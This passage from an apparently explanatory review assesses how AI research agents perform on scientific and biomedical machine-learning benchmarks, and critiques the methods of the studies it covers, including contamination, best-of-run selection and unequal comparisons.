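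The instructions contain no advice about particular benchmarks, but the team wrote them after studying the agents' failures on these same tasks. The results therefore don't show how much the instructions would help on new tasks, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge.

The paper's clearest example of scientific insight is also doubtful. With the instructions, Opus improved the power-grid result by 91%, partly by using the model's prediction as a starting point for solving the physical equations. But on grids this small, an ordinary equation solver gives the exact answer. The benchmark was meant to find a faster alternative to such solvers, yet its metric ignored running time. Without this benchmark, Opus's average would still have roughly doubled, from 7.6% to 16.3%.

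The carbon result is more convincing. The published model predicts one period at a time and feeds each prediction into the next, so errors can build up. With the instructions, Opus switched to a model that predicts the whole period at once, which is also a known technique but suits the problem. The error fell to 0.391, the model ran about 500 times faster, and training took under six GPU-hours.

Neither agent found that solution again when given three days. Opus improved the test error by 8.8%. Codex combined dozens of models and cut the validation error by 37%, but its test error was 25% above the baseline. The team attributes this to overfitting to the validation data. However, Codex's two results aren't directly comparable, because the paper labels the validation result as that of the combined models and the test result as that of a single model.

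### General and biomedical agents on BioML-bench

BioML-bench (2025) has more medicine and biology tasks than AGENT4SCI. It contains nine on drug discovery, six on protein engineering, five on single-cell data and four on medical imaging. Its main score is the percentage of public leaderboard entries that the agent beats.

The original study compared general machine-learning agents with agents built for biomedicine. Martinek, Gariboldi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentomics*, repeat its scores for two of the four fields. The percentages in brackets are the share of runs that produced predictions.

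| Agent | Type | Protein engineering | Drug discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | General | 36.0 (75%) | 31.1 (81%) |
| MLAB | General | 13.5 (100%) | 22.5 (100%) |
| STELLA | Biomedical | 15.4 (88%) | 12.3 (92%) |
| Biomni | Biomedical | 29.9 (100%) | 32.6 (100%) |

Specialisation made no consistent difference. AIDE and Biomni did about equally well, and each type also had a weak agent. The scores leave out failed runs, which favours AIDE. If failures counted as zero, AIDE's scores would fall to 27.0 and 25.0, below Biomni's in both fields, but the differences would still be within the margin of error.

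Martinek and colleagues report that their own agent, Agentomics, beat 75.9% of entries in protein engineering but only 34.3% in drug discovery. They say it outperformed the best human result on all six protein tasks, but this refers to the best of three runs, chosen by test score. The average run beat the best human result on three tasks and equalled it on one. The three runs on a single protein task ranged from 0.247 to 0.934, against a best human score of 0.747.

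### AutoScientists: a team of agents

*AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, May 2026) reports results for a team of nine agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three agents analyse results and propose experiments, and six run them. The agents criticise each other's proposals, keep a shared record of failures and form new groups when progress stalls. The main comparison is with Autoresearch, a single agent that used the same model and the same computing time for experiments.

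| Field | Tasks | Biomni | Autoresearch | AutoScientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical imaging | 4 | 19.0 | 39.6 | 45.8 |
| Drug discovery | 9 | 47.9 | 46.2 | 64.5 |
| Protein engineering | 6 | 93.9 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Single-cell data | 5 | 78.0 | 86.0 | 88.0 |

AutoScientists beat an average of 74.4% of leaderboard entries over the 24 tasks, compared with 66.1% for Autoresearch, but it also used more language-model tokens, so the comparison isn't entirely equal. Scores from the two papers aren't directly comparable, because a change in the test set-up can matter far more than the choice of agent. For example, Biomni scored 29.9 in protein engineering in the original study and 93.9 here.

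An average score for "medicine" means little because results varied so widely across the four imaging tasks. AutoScientists beat 99.3% of entrants at detecting cancer in tissue images, a competition FOREAGENT also used, but only 5.0% at outlining organs in scans of the digestive tract. Outlining needs models that require more computation, and each task had only one graphics processor.

On a third task, predicting a genetic feature of brain tumours, AutoScientists scored an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. It still beat 64.8% of entrants because everyone did badly.

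In *ReX-MLE*, Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar (2025) found a similar weakness on 20 medical-imaging challenges, where even the best agents ranked in the lowest percentiles compared with human experts. The paper points to long training times, large images and specialised data preparation as reasons. Those agents are now a year old, but AutoScientists' result on digestive-tract scans suggests that the weakness persists.

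### What "unseen" means for a commercial model

None of these results measures transfer gain, because that would require a comparison with the same model without its training on machine-learning tasks. The companies release neither that model nor a list of the tasks. A commercial agent may have been trained on thousands of similar problems, including some from the same sciences.

The benchmarks may also have been in the training data. All 20 in AGENT4SCI appeared between 2023 and 2025, and BioML-bench uses old Kaggle competitions and other public leaderboards. Zhong and colleagues do not report testing for this.

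Every agent in AGENT4SCI receives the paper and the code, so remembering the published method would give no advantage. Remembering the test answers or a better method published later would help. If this kind of memory explained the results, gains should be larger on older benchmarks, which have had more time to attract better methods. The four agents' average gain was instead smaller on the seven older benchmarks (3.4%) than on the 13 from 2025 (10.2%), though the medians were closer (4.0% and 5.4%).

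This is weak evidence against memory as the main explanation. Researchers have also had less time to improve on the newer benchmarks, so the published results on them may be easier to beat. A proper test would use unpublished datasets, or benchmarks from before and after each model's training cutoff. The study comes closest to this with a task that uses a larger power grid and a new metric that accounts for speed. Given three days and the written instructions, Opus reduced the error by 88% and Codex by 99.5%. The agents had presumably never seen this exact task, but its data and the original paper were public.

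### Why some fields improved more than others

Distance from the models' training data could explain the differences between fields, but nobody outside the companies that trained them can measure it, and the results don't clearly support this explanation. Differences within a field are often larger than those between fields, as with Mars images and transient objects in astronomy. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found in *BioXArena* that none of 11 agent configurations led in every biomedical field.

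Part of the difference comes from the scale. AGENT4SCI reports improvement relative to the baseline, so the same gain in points looks bigger when the baseline is low. On transient objects, the score rose from 82.8 to 84.1, a gain of 1.5%. On finding the places where drugs can bind to proteins, it rose from 38.3 to 42.8, a gain of 11.8%. Yet each gain closed about 7% of the gap to a perfect score of 100.

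The strength of the published result probably matters too, though it is hard to measure. The models in the two ecology papers were untuned, while the one in the paper on transient objects was tuned, which seems to explain the contrast between them. Across the whole set, however, the agents' average gain was larger on the ten benchmarks with tuned baselines (10.3%) than on the ten without (5.3%). A carefully tuned model can still be the wrong type, as on the Mars benchmark.

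Martinek and colleagues found that validation scores predicted test scores less well in drug discovery than in their other fields. Published methods in drug discovery are also hard to beat. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ADMET-EvO*, built an agent for 22 public tasks on how drugs behave in the body. It scored 96.77 on a scale where 100 means matching the best result on every task, barely ahead of the best published method at 96.64. Its errors were about 15% lower than average on the quarter of test molecules most similar to the training molecules. Generalisation here depends on how similar the test molecules are to the training molecules in the same dataset, whatever the language model trained on.

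A small gain also doesn't mean that the limit has been reached, because the same model may get much further in a different scaffold. On ProteinGym, a benchmark on the effects of protein mutations, the agents in AGENT4SCI started from Kermut, the top method on the public leaderboard, and the best agent, Sonnet 4.6, improved it by 1.1%. AutoScientists, a different scaffold, used the same language model and starting point but developed its method on a single protein dataset. Applied unchanged to all 217 datasets, that method raised the average correlation from 0.657 to 0.700, a gain of 6.5%, although its squared error was slightly worse.
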